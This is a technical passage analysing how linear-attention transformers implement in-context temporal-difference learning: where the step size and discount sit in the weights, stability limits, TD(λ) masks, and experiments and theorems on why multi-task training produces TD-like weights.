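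### Features, columns and the factor 1/n

The effective step size also depends on the scale of the input. Multiplying all features in the prompt by $s$, for current states, successors and the query alike, gives the same value estimates as keeping the original features and multiplying the step size by $s^2$. One factor of $s$ comes from the update direction $\phi_j$ and the other from the features of the state whose value we estimate. For example, a step size of 1 with features of length 2 is equivalent to a step size of 4 with features of length 1. Comparing the step sizes of two trained networks therefore makes little sense unless their features have the same scale. The discount doesn't depend on this scale, because $s$ multiplies the current and successor features equally.

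The factor $1/n$ in the attention layer turns a sum over transitions into an average, so the step size does not grow with the length of the prompt. Without the factor, the same weights would give a step size of $n\eta c$. Wang, Chandra and Zhang omit the factor, so in the two-state chain their weights of 1 would give a step size of 2.

Even with the factor, padding a prompt with columns of zeros reduces the effective step size. A column of zeros adds nothing to the sum, because its score with every other column is zero, but it still adds 1 to $n$. If half of a prompt is padding, the network divides the sum by twice the number of transitions, which halves the effective step size.

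### How large can the step size be?

Theorem 1 holds for every step size, including those at which TD diverges. The largest one that still converges follows from the form $w_{l+1} = w_l + \alpha(b - Aw_l)$. If $w_*$ is the solution of $Aw = b$, subtracting it from both sides gives

$$w_{l+1} - w_* = (I - \alpha A)(w_l - w_*)$$

Each layer multiplies the error by the same matrix. The error shrinks to zero from any starting point exactly when every eigenvalue of $I - \alpha A$ has an absolute value below 1. Writing $\rho$ for an eigenvalue of $A$, which may be a complex number because $A$ isn't symmetric in general, the condition is $|1 - \alpha\rho| < 1$. Squaring and rearranging gives

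$$\alpha < \min_\rho \frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(\rho)}{|\rho|^2}$$

provided that every eigenvalue has a positive real part. If one of them has a negative real part, as can happen with data from another policy, no positive step size works.

In the two-state chain the eigenvalues are $(1-\gamma)/2$ and $(1+\gamma)/2$, or 0.05 and 0.95. The smaller applies to errors that shift both estimates equally, and the larger to errors in the difference between them. The stability limit on the step size is $2/0.95$, about 2.1. The best constant step size is 2, at which each layer removes 10% of the error in both directions. A smaller discount raises the limit (to about 2.8 at a discount of 0.45), so in a network where $k$ and $c$ can vary separately, changing the ratio also changes the limit.

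For one-hot features there is a bound that requires no eigenvalues. Let $f$ be the largest share of the transitions in the prompt that start from any one state. If every state occurs as a starting state, all step sizes below

$$\frac{2}{(1+\gamma)\,f}$$

are safe, because each layer then reduces the largest error among the states. In the two-state chain $f = 1/2$, and the bound equals the true limit. It can also be far too cautious. In the one-state example from the beginning, $f = 1$ and the bound is about 1.05, although TD converges there for any step size below 20.

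The limit on the step size depends on the task through $A$, but a network with fixed weights has to use one step size for all its tasks. The limit also concerns only what happens after many layers. A trained network whose weights imply an unstable step size can therefore still predict well at the depth for which it was trained, although it would predict poorly if it were looped for longer. With a step size of 2.2, for example, 15 layers take the estimates for the two-state chain to about (2.91, 5.35). The sum of squared errors is then 3.4, compared with 10.7 for the stable step size of 1. After 60 layers, the difference between the two estimates would be about −92, when it should be 0.53.

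### Different step sizes in different layers

When the layers have separate weights, as in the hand-built 15-layer network, each can have its own step size $\alpha_l = \eta_l c_l$, and each has its own rescaling ambiguity. As long as the discount is the same throughout, the error after $L$ layers is

$$w_L - w_* = (I - \alpha_{L-1}A)\cdots(I - \alpha_1 A)(I - \alpha_0 A)(w_0 - w_*)$$

The product has to be small, but individual factors can be large. In the two-state chain, two layers give the exact answer if their step sizes are the reciprocals of the two eigenvalues, about 1.05 and 20. The layer with step size 1.05 takes the estimates from (0, 0) to (0, 0.526), which makes both TD errors 0.474. The layer with step size 20 then adds ten times that error to each estimate (the step size is divided by the number of transitions, which is two), giving (4.74, 5.26). The order of the layers doesn't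 affect the result, although the intermediate estimates would be (0, 10) with the large step first.

A step size of 20 is almost ten times the limit for repeated use. It works here because the other layer removes, before or after it, the part of the error that it would inflate. The two layers still use only the next two rewards, as one would expect from two TD updates. The large step size extrapolates correctly from those rewards because somebody chose it for this chain. If both states instead led to A or B with equal probability, and the prompt reflected this, the same two layers would multiply the error in the difference between the estimates by about −4.3.

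This trick does not work in a looped transformer, since all its layers share one step size. Because of the trick, a network with separate layers may have no single step size to report. It has a list of $L$ step sizes, and quite different lists can have similar effects on the tasks the network is given.

### A step size for each direction

The matrix $C_l$ in Theorem 1 need not be a multiple of the identity. If it is diagonal, each feature has its own step size. If it is symmetric, it has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and the layer multiplies the part of the update along each one by its eigenvalue. This is preconditioning in a TD layer, and an ordinary step size is the special case in which all the eigenvalues are equal. With a corner entry of $\eta$ in $P$, the effective preconditioner is $\eta C_l$, so the rescaling ambiguity affects its overall size but not the ratios between its entries.

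The previous section gave a matrix that solves the two-state chain in a single layer, with 10.53 on the diagonal and 9.47 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are again 20, for raising both estimates together, and 1.05, for changing the difference between them. The matrix applies each of these step sizes only to its own kind of change, while the two-layer network above applies both, one after the other, to every change.

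If the preconditioner is singular, the network cannot move $w$ in some directions, so the estimates may never reach the solution of $Aw = b$. Stability depends on the eigenvalues of $\eta CA$ instead of those of $\alpha A$.

The discount is less tolerant of general matrices. Let the two active blocks of $Q$ be $-C^\top$ and $K^\top$, with no relation between them. In a looped transformer with an invertible $C$, the same induction shows that the layer computes the TD errors

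$$R_{j+1} + \phi_{j+1}^\top\left(\gamma K C^{-1}\right) w_l - \phi_j^\top w_l$$

The matrix $\gamma KC^{-1}$ replaces the single number that TD uses as its discount. The network has a discount in the ordinary sense only if $K$ is a multiple of $C$. Otherwise, different directions in feature space have different discounts. In the two-state chain, a diagonal $KC^{-1}$ with entries 1 and 0.5 would discount the next state's value by 0.9 when that state is A and by 0.45 when it is B. The estimates would converge to about (0.76, 1.68), which are not the chain's values at any single discount. In a trained network, the blocks $K$ and $C$ are never exact multiples of each other. The ratio of their average diagonal entries, which is $k/c$ in the simple case, can still summarise them, but it describes the network well only if the remainder is small.

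### The decay in TD(λ)

Wang and colleagues put the third setting of TD($\lambda$) in the mask, where the entry in row $m$ and column $j$ is $\lambda^{m-j}$ wherever $m \ge j$ among the data columns. The update direction for transition $m$ then changes from $\phi_m$ to

$$e_m = \phi_m + \lambda\phi_{m-1} + \lambda^2\phi_{m-2} + \dots$$

This vector, the eligibility trace, satisfies $e_m = \lambda e_{m-1} + \phi_m$, and that is also the recursion in the paper's corollary.

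The usual definition, also given in the paper's background section, is $e_m = \gamma\lambda e_{m-1} + \phi_m$, which has the discount as an additional factor. The two versions agree only if the $\lambda$ in the mask stands for what is normally $\gamma\lambda$. To run standard TD($\lambda$) with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the mask needs powers of 0.45. With the same $\gamma$, a mask with powers of 0.9 gives the usual $\lambda = 1$, which corresponds to Monte Carlo evaluation. A mask value above 0.9 would correspond to a $\lambda$ greater than 1, outside the normal range.

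This is mostly a matter of notation, but it affects where the discount appears. In standard TD($\lambda$) the discount appears in both the prompt and the mask, so changing it requires changing both. Lowering the factor in the prompt from 0.9 to 0.6 while leaving the mask's factor at 0.45 would raise the usual $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.75. If the blocks of $Q$ also have a ratio other than 1, the mask has to contain powers of $\gamma_{\text{eff}}\lambda$.

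The mask also makes the first layer's update depend on the discount. In the two-state chain, the first update with powers of 0.45 in the mask gives (0.225, 0.5) instead of TD(0)'s (0, 0.5), because the reward for leaving B also raises the estimate for A, the state before it.

### Other designs

Researchers have constructed weights for several related algorithms, and they put the step size and the discount in different places. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) covers two control methods, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA estimates the value of each action in each state, using the next action the agent actually takes. Actor-critic adjusts a policy alongside its value estimates. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* gives the design for Q-learning, and *Beyond Linear Attention*, by Xie and colleagues, gives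 the design for TD with softmax attention. In the table, "value block" and "score block" mean the parts of the matrices that play the roles of $P$ and $Q$, whatever letters the papers use.

| Design | Step size | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| TD(0), Wang and colleagues | Corner of the value matrix times the score blocks | Prompt |
| TD($\lambda$), Wang and colleagues | As for TD(0) | Prompt, and the mask if $\lambda$ has its usual meaning |
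| SARSA, Liang and Lai | Value block, $\alpha I$ | Prompt |
| Actor-critic, Liang and Lai | Two value blocks, $\alpha I$ for the policy and $\beta I$ for the values | Prompt, in two sets of rows |
| Q-learning, *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* | Value block of the second layer, $(\alpha/c)I$ | Score block of the second layer, $c\gamma I$ in the simplest case |
| Softmax TD, Xie and colleagues | Scale of the value matrix, set to 1 | Fixed shift operation |

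The published weights have the step size and discount in these positions, but in the linear-attention designs, other weights can compute the same function with them elsewhere. Liang and Lai point out that multiplying the score matrix by any nonzero $c$ and dividing the value matrix by $c$ gives the same function, so the correct weights form a continuous family. Their $\alpha$ appears alone in a value block only because they fix the corresponding entries of the score matrix at 1 and −1.

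The discount appears in two places in the actor-critic prompt. It multiplies the successor features, as in TD, and its powers $\gamma^0, \gamma^1, \gamma^2, \dots$ multiply the rows that determine the direction of the policy update, so that later steps of the trajectory count for less. Changing a ratio in the score matrix would alter only the first use.

Q-learning is the only design in the table with the discount in the trainable weights. Its prompt has to list the features of every possible next action, and it lists them without $\gamma$. The first layer averages these features and multiplies the result by an invertible matrix $L$. A score block in the second layer, $c\gamma L^{-\top}$, undoes $L$ and applies the discount. Any invertible $L$ works. If $L = I$, the block is $c\gamma I$, and one can read the discount as a ratio to the neighbouring block $-cI$, just as with $k$ and $c$. If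 $L = \gamma I$, the block is $cI$ and the ratio is 1, because the first layer has already discounted the features, as a person does when preparing the prompt for TD. Finding the discount in a trained network of this kind therefore requires combining weights from both layers.

In Softmax TD, the discount is in a fixed operation after each attention step, not in the prompt or the trainable weights. This operation copies every state's value estimate to the column of the preceding transition and multiplies it by $\gamma$. The step size is 1 in the published version, and multiplying the value matrix by $\alpha_l$ restores a general step size. In linear attention, a change in the scale of the score matrix can cancel a change in the scale of the value matrix, which hides the step size. This doesn't work in Softmax TD because softmax isn't proportional to its input. Doubling the scores changes how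 sharply the attention concentrates on similar states, and halving the value matrix does not cancel that.

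## Does training on many tasks produce these weights?

To test whether training finds the weights that provably implement TD, Wang and colleagues started a transformer from small random weights, left every entry of $P$ and $Q$ free to change, and trained it to predict values on thousands of random tasks. The trained matrices had the pattern of the TD construction. The plots suggest that the effective discount is close to the one in the prompt, but the paper does not report the step size.

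### Multi-task TD

The training procedure, multi-task TD, applies TD to the transformer's own weights. The output of the network, $\mathrm{TF}(Z)$, takes the place of the linear estimate $w^\top\phi(s)$. The steps are:

1. Draw a random task, which consists of a starting distribution, transition probabilities, rewards and features.
2. Simulate one long trajectory of this task.
3. Put a window of $n$ consecutive transitions into the data columns of a prompt $Z$, with the state that follows the window as the query.
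4. Build a second prompt $Z'$ by moving the window and the query one step forward.
5. Update the weights, using both outputs and the reward $R$ that the process gives between the two query states.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the trajectory ends, then draw a new task.

With $\theta$ for all the entries of $P$ and $Q$, and $\beta$ for the training learning rate, the update in step 5 is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \left( R + \gamma\, \mathrm{TF}(Z'; \theta) - \mathrm{TF}(Z; \theta) \right) \nabla_\theta \mathrm{TF}(Z; \theta)$$

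The rule treats the target as a constant, as ordinary TD does, so it differentiates only the output for $Z$. In the slides for their follow-up paper, Wang, Chandra and Zhang describe the rule as regular semi-gradient TD with a context added to the input.

The error in this update depends on the network only through its final outputs. It has no term for the intermediate layers, an inner update or an inner step size, but the discount appears twice. In the target it determines which predictions are correct, and in the prompt it scales the successor features. The discount was 0.9 in both places in the main experiments.

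### Random versions of Boyan's chain

The training tasks were random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem from a 1999 paper by Justin Boyan. The chain has ten states. The process moves one or two states ahead from each of the first eight, with probabilities that vary by state and task. The ninth state always leads to the tenth, and the tenth can lead to any state, including itself. Wang and colleagues drew every reward and feature independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. With only four features for ten states, a weight vector usually cannot fit the true values exactly, so some error remains however well the network evaluates the policy.

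The main experiment used a looped transformer with three layers and a context length of 30. The layers shared one $P$ and one $Q$, each nine by nine, so the model had 162 trainable parameters. Training used 4,000 tasks with about 320 updates per task, for a total of roughly 1.3 million updates. Training one network took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. The researchers repeated the procedure with 30 random seeds.

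In $P$, the bottom-right entry grew during training, while the average absolute value of the other 80 entries stayed close to zero. In $Q$, the trace of the upper-left block (the sum of its diagonal entries) approached −4 and the trace of the block to its right approached 4, matching the traces of $-I$ and $I$ for four features. The average absolute value of the other 73 entries, which include the off-diagonal entries of both blocks, stayed near zero.

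These figures refer to the rescaled matrices described in the previous section, in which no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value and each trace lies between −4 and 4. A trace near −4 therefore means that all four diagonal entries are close to −1, about the largest magnitude any entry in $Q$ can have. The other trace is near 4, so the diagonal entries of the second block are all close to 1.

Training also left the second row of blocks in $Q$ near zero, which rules out the residual gradient method. Wang and colleagues point out that this agrees with long experience in reinforcement learning, where TD usually outperforms the simple residual gradient method.

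### One layer, four layers and separate layers

With two or four shared layers, the same training again produced the TD pattern, and the match improved with more layers. With one layer, it produced the weights of Corollary 1, in which the second block of $Q$ is zero.

This block cannot affect the output of a one-layer network, so the prediction error never changes it. Its entries start small, and during training only weight decay changes them, an optimiser setting that pulls all weights slightly towards zero. The one-layer result is therefore evidence only about the 45 entries that do affect the output. Of these, training increased the corner of $P$ and the diagonal of the first block and left the rest small.

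The same applies to the last layer of a network whose layers have separate weights, which partly explains why the second block fades, as described in the previous section. The first layer of that network came close to the construction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the layers take on slightly different roles and together carry out TD. They could not determine whether this is true from the weights alone, so they also compared predictions.

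### Does the network predict what TD would predict?

For this comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the trained network and a reference version of batch TD the same contexts and computed three measures:

- The value difference is the squared difference between the two sets of value estimates, averaged over states according to how often the process visits them.
- Implicit weight similarity compares weight vectors. The researchers find the linear function of the features that best fits the network's estimates and compute the cosine of the angle between its weights and those of TD. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.
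- Sensitivity similarity compares how the two estimates respond to small changes in the query's features. It is the cosine between the two gradients, again averaged over states.

With shared layers, both similarities were near 1 by the end of training at all four depths, and the value difference approached zero. A larger run, with eight features, 20 states and contexts of 60 transitions, gave the same result. With separate layers, the similarities rose to near 1 and the value difference fell considerably within a few hundred tasks. Wang and colleagues regard the weights as the stronger evidence for linear attention and the three measures as a supplement that becomes important for softmax attention.

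The measures differ in how much they reveal about the step size. The length of a vector doesn't affect a cosine. In a one-layer network, changing the step size only stretches or shrinks the weight vector $w_1$, so neither similarity can detect the change. With more layers the direction changes too, but perhaps not by much. The two-state chain from the earlier sections gives an idea of the size of the effect. The table compares three-layer TD at a step size of 1 and a discount of 0.9 with two altered versions:

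| Step size | Discount | Weights for (A, B) | Cosine with first row | Value difference from first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | (0.45, 0.98) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | (0.14, 0.59) | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.45 | (0.23, 0.90) | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Halving either the step size or the discount leaves the cosine similarity at 0.98, which many readers would call near 1. The value difference is more sensitive, especially to the step size. These results come from only one small chain, and random features might separate the versions more clearly. Still, similarities near 1 in a shallow network are weak evidence about either setting.

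The reference TD also needs a step size. Wang and colleagues fitted it separately from the trained network. They built a transformer with the exact TD weights and $C_l = \alpha I$, so that $\alpha$ was its only free parameter, and trained it by multi-task TD. They report that $\alpha$ converged quickly, but do not say to what value.

So training on predictions can settle on a definite step size, at least when TD with a constant step size is the only algorithm available. That step size can differ for other tasks or depths. On the two-state chain, the step size that minimises the squared value error is about 10.5 for one layer, 2.7 for three and 2.1 for 15. The three-layer value is above the stability limit for this chain.

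The value differences are small, so the full network, with all its entries free, predicts much the same values as TD with the fitted $\alpha$. Its effective step size is therefore probably close to $\alpha$. A later section discusses the harder question of how closely predictions determine the step size.

### CartPole

All the tasks so far are chains that run mostly in one direction, and the pattern might depend on that. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with CartPole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Each task had its own masses, pole length, gravity, force and time step. A random policy pushed the cart right with a fixed probability, regardless of what the pole was doing. When the pole fell or the cart left the track, the simulation restarted.

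A CartPole state consists of four continuous numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The researchers used tile coding, which divides the state space into cells, to give states random features in place of these numbers, and random rewards between −1 and 1. With four features, three shared layers, 10,000 tasks and contexts of 250 transitions, the weights again converged to the TD pattern, with some noise.

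This extends the result to much more complicated transitions, but not to the usual CartPole features, since position and velocity differ in scale and in how quickly they change. The features here still came from a distribution that treats all directions alike, which makes it natural for $C$ to be a multiple of the identity.

### When in-context TD did not appear

In-context TD did not appear when every task had the same starting distribution and transition probabilities, or when every task had the same features. Wang and colleagues conclude that the task distribution must be difficult enough. They mention this in two sentences and give no weights or errors for the failed runs.

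Variety in the training tasks would matter because it limits the shortcuts a network can learn. If transitions and features were both fixed, the matrix $A$ in the TD equation $Aw = b$ would be nearly the same for every task, and only the rewards would differ. A network could then learn the inverse of $A$ as its preconditioner and get close to the answer in a single layer. If only the features are fixed, this shortcut is less exact, but the network can still treat some directions in feature space differently from others, because those directions are the same in every task. If only the transitions are fixed, it is less clear what shortcut the network could use.

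The networks in the failed runs may still implement a form of TD. By Theorem 1, a preconditioner suited to particular features still gives a form of TD, although the plotted blocks would no longer look like $-I$ and $I$. Distinguishing preconditioned TD from a different algorithm would require checking whether the second block is still the negative of the first.

The number of tasks can matter as well as their variety. When Liang and Lai trained linear attention to imitate a teacher algorithm, the network's results on new tasks improved as they added training tasks, and matched the teacher's at 5,000 tasks.

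### Training with Monte Carlo returns

All these experiments used TD to train the network, and the network also learned to run TD. The forward pass might have taken the form of TD because TD was the training rule. Wang, Chandra and Zhang tested this by training one set of networks with multi-task TD and another with Monte Carlo returns.

They trained networks with 30 shared layers on 20,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, this time with five states and a discount of 0.9, and ran 20 trials for each training rule. Each task contributed one update, averaged over 64 query states. In the Monte Carlo version, the training target for a query state is the discounted sum of rewards from a separate 200-step simulation that starts at that state. Cutting the sum off there makes practically no difference, because $0.9^{200}$ is less than one in a billion.

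The training prompts also differ from those in the earlier experiments. They describe the task completely, in the format used in the paper's convergence proof. Each state has one column, which contains its one-hot features and expected successor features.

Both training rules produced the TD pattern, with mild noise. The pattern also appeared with 5, 10 and 60 layers, with chains of three and ten states, and after training on a different family of tasks, called Loop, in which the states form a ring with random extra connections.

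Wang, Chandra and Zhang then tested the networks on sampled transitions instead of complete descriptions. On ten new tasks per trial, the error fell steadily as the context grew from 5 to 100 transitions. Networks trained on Loop tasks also improved with context on Boyan's chains, which were not in their training data. All these networks learned their weights in training, unlike the hand-built 15-layer network described at the beginning.

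Monte Carlo training does not bootstrap, but it led to an inner algorithm that does, so the inner algorithm cannot simply be a copy of the training rule. However, an inner Monte Carlo method was not really available. It would need to add up the rewards along a trajectory, and the training prompts contain no trajectory. The mask is also the one for TD(0), which doesn't pass TD errors back to earlier states. The experiment therefore shows that TD can emerge without TD in the training rule, but not that training would produce TD rather than Monte Carlo if both were possible.

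The results also complicate the earlier finding about fixed features, because the TD pattern appeared with one-hot features, which are the same in every task. Depth does not explain the difference, since the pattern appeared with five layers as well as with 30. With 30 layers, TD's error on such prompts is at most about 4% of the largest true value, which leaves little for a shortcut to improve, but with five layers the error can be as large as 59%. A likelier reason is that one-hot features all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, whereas four random features for ten states, once fixed, have particular lengths and correlations that a preconditioner could exploit. Neither paper tests this. The safest conclusion is that fixed features can prevent the pattern but do not always do so.

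### What the plots preserve

Both papers plot the trained matrices after scaling them to the range from −1 to 1. In the notation of the previous section, with $\eta$ for the corner of $P$ and $-c$ and $k$ for the diagonals of the two blocks of $Q$, dividing each matrix by its largest entry preserves the following:

- the pattern, meaning which entries are large and which are small compared with the largest in the same matrix;
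- the opposite signs of the two blocks of $Q$;
- the sign of the step size $\eta c$, because Wang and colleagues negated either both matrices or neither;
- the ratio $k/c$, and with it the effective discount.

The size of $\eta c$ is lost, as the previous section explained. Wang and colleagues write that the trained weights match the construction with $C_l = I$ up to a scaling factor, so their statement is not a measurement of the step size.

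The evidence on the discount is better but imprecise. Two traces that approach −4 and 4 imply a ratio near 1, and so an effective discount near the prompt's 0.9. Neither paper gives numerical values for the final traces. This matters because in the earlier two-state example, a 5% mismatch between the blocks nearly doubled the sum of the limits.

It is also unclear why the ratio is near 1. Neither paper includes networks trained on unscaled successor features, or with one discount in the prompt and another in the target. In either case, a network that learned to predict correctly by TD would need a ratio other than 1. Either experiment would show whether training adjusts the ratio to the task or tends towards equal blocks for some other reason.

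The heat maps in both papers also show averages over many networks. Averaging shrinks deviations that vary randomly between seeds by a factor of about 5.5 for 30 networks and 4.5 for 20, so a single network may look less tidy than the plot. The first paper's curves of average absolute values are a useful check, because absolute values cannot cancel if they are taken before averaging. The second paper shows only the mean matrices.

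Wang, Chandra and Zhang remark that even the noise looks very similar under the two training rules, and suspect that both rules converge to the same weights, which seems plausible. If the two sets of trials used different random seeds, deviations from plain TD that remain after averaging and appear under both rules are probably not noise. They may be small, systematic changes that improve predictions on these tasks.

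In the second paper, even the definition of the step size is uncertain. The formula for the attention layer has no factor $1/n$, so the effective step size is $n\eta c$. With $\eta c = 1$, as in the paper's theorem, the effective step size is 5 for the training prompts and 100 for a test prompt with 100 transitions. The stability limit for a chain of five states is at most 10 if no state leads back to itself, and usually only a little higher in Boyan's chain, where only the last state can lead back to itself. At a step size of 100, the estimates would explode long before the 30th layer, but in the experiment the error fell as the context grew to 100 transitions. Either the program included a normalisation that the formula omits, or $\eta c$ was far below 1, which would have made the networks converge very slowly on their training prompts. A normalisation seems more likely, but the paper does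 not mention one.

Neither paper reports $\eta c$ for a trained network, even in the appendices. The closest quantity is the fitted $\alpha$ of the reference TD, but neither paper gives its value. Training takes 20 minutes per network, so rerunning the first paper's experiment with all 30 seeds would take about ten hours on a single processor. Anyone who did this could calculate the step size from the raw weights and check whether it is similar across seeds.

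## Why would training on predictions lead to TD weights?

Multi-task TD trains only the network's final predictions, yet it repeatedly produced the TD pattern in the weights. Two theorems partly explain this. One uses symmetries of the random features to show how whole blocks of weights can remain scalar multiples of the identity. The other shows that if a very deep network has TD weights, training makes no correction to them on average.

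### What symmetric features do to the weights

Wang and colleagues proved the symmetry theorem for a simplified version of multi-task TD. The network has one layer, and each training step uses the average update over all tasks and trajectories instead of a single sampled one:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \beta_k\,\Delta(\theta_k), \qquad \Delta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R + \gamma\,\mathrm{TF}(Z';\theta) - \mathrm{TF}(Z;\theta)\right)\nabla_\theta \mathrm{TF}(Z;\theta)\right]$$

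Here $\beta_k$ is the training learning rate. The theorem concerns weights of the form

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \eta \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} -cI & 0 & 0 \\ -c'I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

where $\eta$, $c$ and $c'$ can be any numbers. (The paper leaves out the minus signs, which gives the same set.) If the weights have this form at one step, they keep it at every later step, though the three numbers may change. A set that the updates cannot leave is called an invariant set.

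The theorem assumes that the features are independent of the starting distribution, transition probabilities and rewards. It also assumes that their distribution stays the same if we reorder the features or flip the sign of any feature in all states at once. Features drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the main experiments, satisfy both assumptions.

The gradient for the entry in row 1, column 2 of the upper-left block of $Q$ contains feature 1 of a context state times feature 2 of the query. Flipping the sign of feature 1 in every state reverses this gradient but leaves the predictions unchanged, because a network in the family uses features only through dot products between states. Every task therefore has an equally likely counterpart with the opposite update, so the average update is zero. The same is true of every other off-diagonal entry.

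A diagonal entry's gradient contains the same feature twice, once from each state, so flipping the feature's sign doesn't change the gradient's sign, and its average can be nonzero. Swapping features 1 and 2 swaps the updates to the first two diagonal entries. Both versions of the task are equally likely, so the two averages must be equal. Each block therefore changes by a multiple of the identity. With four features, this argument reduces the 45 weights that affect a one-layer network's output to three numbers.

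A single number can serve as the step size because no feature differs from any other on average, so nothing in training would make one feature's step size larger than another's. The theorem holds for every value of $\eta c$, so it doesn't restrict that number.

Features that are the same in every task violate the sign-flip assumption, which is consistent with the TD pattern not appearing when Wang and colleagues fixed the features. But one-hot features also violate the assumption, and training still produced the pattern with them, so the pattern does not require sign-flip symmetry.

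The published theorem covers only one layer, but the symmetry argument extends to any depth. If we flip or reorder the features in the prompt and transform $P$ and $Q$ to match, the output of a linear-attention network stays the same. The same averaging then shows that a looped transformer has an invariant set described by ten numbers, one for each of the four feature blocks and the corner in each matrix. This larger set contains the blocks $-cI$ and $kI$ for every $c$ and $k$, so it includes every combination of effective step size and effective discount. It also contains the residual gradient method.

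### Only part of the family is TD

With weights from the three-number family, a one-layer network computes

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} R_{j+1}\left(c\,\phi_j + c'\gamma\,\phi_{j+1}\right)$$

This is one TD update with step size $\eta c$ when $c' = 0$, and one residual-gradient update when $c' = -c$. If $c'$ is positive, each reward also raises the estimate for the next state, which TD(0) never does.

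Setting $c' = 0$ does not always give the most accurate predictions. In the two-state chain from the earlier sections, the formula gives estimates of $0.45\,\eta c'$ for A and $0.5\,\eta c$ for B. With $c' = 0$, the estimate for A is zero whatever the step size. With $c' = c$ and $\eta c = 10.53$, the estimates are (4.74, 5.26), which are the true values. This works because A comes after the rewarded state B and also leads directly back to B. Few states in a longer chain are in that position, but the example shows that a non-TD member of the family can predict better than any TD member.

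The average update can also move $c'$ away from zero. If the rewards and feature entries are all independent and centred on zero, and no state leads directly to itself, then $\Delta(\theta)$ at $c' = 0$ with a positive step size increases $c'$. This happens because random feature vectors overlap, so some of the current state's reward enters the estimate for the next state, which is part of the training target. The $c'$ term contains the same overlap, so increasing $c'$ helps the network match its own target. The effect is probably small, since this block stayed close to zero in the one-layer experiments. But the invariant set does not require the block to be exactly zero, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it does.

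The theorem also gives no information about the discount, which has no effect on the output of a one-layer TD network.

It is not known whether training ever enters the invariant set. Training starts from random weights outside the set, and the symmetry that holds on average across tasks does not hold for a single sampled task. An invariant set also doesn't have to attract nearby weights. Wang, Chandra and Zhang point out that the earlier result covers only one layer, that the set contains more than the weights seen in experiments, and that nobody has shown that training converges to the set.

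### The norm of the expected update

To deal with deeper networks, they asked whether TD weights minimise some pretraining loss. The difficulty is that TD, as a semi-gradient method, has no obvious loss. They used the norm of the expected update instead:

$$J(\theta) = \left\lVert \Delta(\theta) \right\rVert_1$$

$J$ is the sum, over all weights, of the absolute value of the average update. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the average update is zero, in which case the weights change only through random fluctuations. Gradient TD methods, a family of algorithms from 2008 and 2009, minimise the same kind of quantity for linear value estimates.

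A network can have a low $J$ and still predict inaccurately. If every entry of $P$ and $Q$ is zero, the network predicts 0 for every state, and its gradient is also zero because the output depends on products of entries from both matrices. Such a network therefore has $J = 0$ at any depth without any training. Wang, Chandra and Zhang exclude this case by fixing the corner of $P$ at 1.

### Why a deep TD network leaves nothing to correct

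Their proof uses the complete prompt described earlier, for which each layer replaces $w$ with $r + \gamma T w$ ($r$ holds the rewards and $T$ the transition probabilities). Starting from zero, $L$ layers give

$$w_L = \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} (\gamma T)^k r$$

The network adds up the next $L$ expected rewards, correctly discounted, and omits all later ones. The true values are the same sum without an end, so the error is

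$$v - w_L = (\gamma T)^L v$$

Multiplying by $T$ cannot increase the largest entry, so the error shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^L$, which proves the convergence with depth mentioned earlier.

The TD error of the trained network's output, averaged over the next state, is even simpler:

$$r + \gamma T w_L - w_L = (\gamma T)^L r$$

Every term cancels except the discounted reward expected $L$ steps ahead, which is the first reward the network leaves out. The average TD error therefore also shrinks like $\gamma^L$.

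The training update is this error times the gradient of the output, and the gradient might grow with depth. In a looped transformer, a small change in $Q$ alters the computation in every layer, and later layers build on the altered results. Wang, Chandra and Zhang show that the gradient of each data column's bottom entry grows by at most a constant per layer. The query column adds up contributions from all the layers, so its gradient grows at most quadratically. For some constants $\nu$, $\xi$ and $C$ that don't depend on $L$, this gives

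$$J(\theta^{\mathrm{TD}}_L) \le C\,\gamma^L\left(\frac{L^2+L}{2}\,\nu + L\,\xi\right)$$

The exponential factor eventually outweighs the polynomial one, so $J$ goes to zero as $L$ goes to infinity. Since $J$ cannot be negative, the TD weights are a global minimiser in this limiting sense.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor $\gamma^L(L^2+L)/2$ rises with depth before it falls. It is about 4.4 for three layers, 20 for 30 layers and 3.3 for 60, so the bound is hardly better at 60 layers than at three. The bound is also much looser than necessary. The bottom entries of the data columns are TD errors, which shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ per layer. Taking this into account shows that the gradient stays below a fixed limit at every depth, and $J$ itself then shrinks like $\gamma^L$.

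The result for Monte Carlo training follows in the same way, except that the target is now the observed return. The average return is the true value, so the average error is $v - w_L$, which again shrinks like $\gamma^L$. The gradient is the same as before. TD weights therefore also minimise the corresponding loss for Monte Carlo training. This fits the experiments in which both training rules produced the same pattern. In both cases the average update vanishes because the predictions become exact.

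### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies only when all layers share their weights. Only the bottom row of $P$ may be nonzero, with its corner fixed at 1, and the last row and column of $Q$ must be zero. For a five-state process, these constraints leave 110 of the 242 entries in $P$ and $Q$ free. The states must be one-hot, and the prompt must contain the exact transition probabilities.

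The theorem's most serious restriction is that it holds only in the limit of infinite depth. At any finite depth, the TD weights generally have a small but positive $J$, and other weights may have a smaller one. So the theorem doesn't show that TD weights minimise $J$ for the three-layer networks of the first paper, or even for the 30-layer networks of the second.

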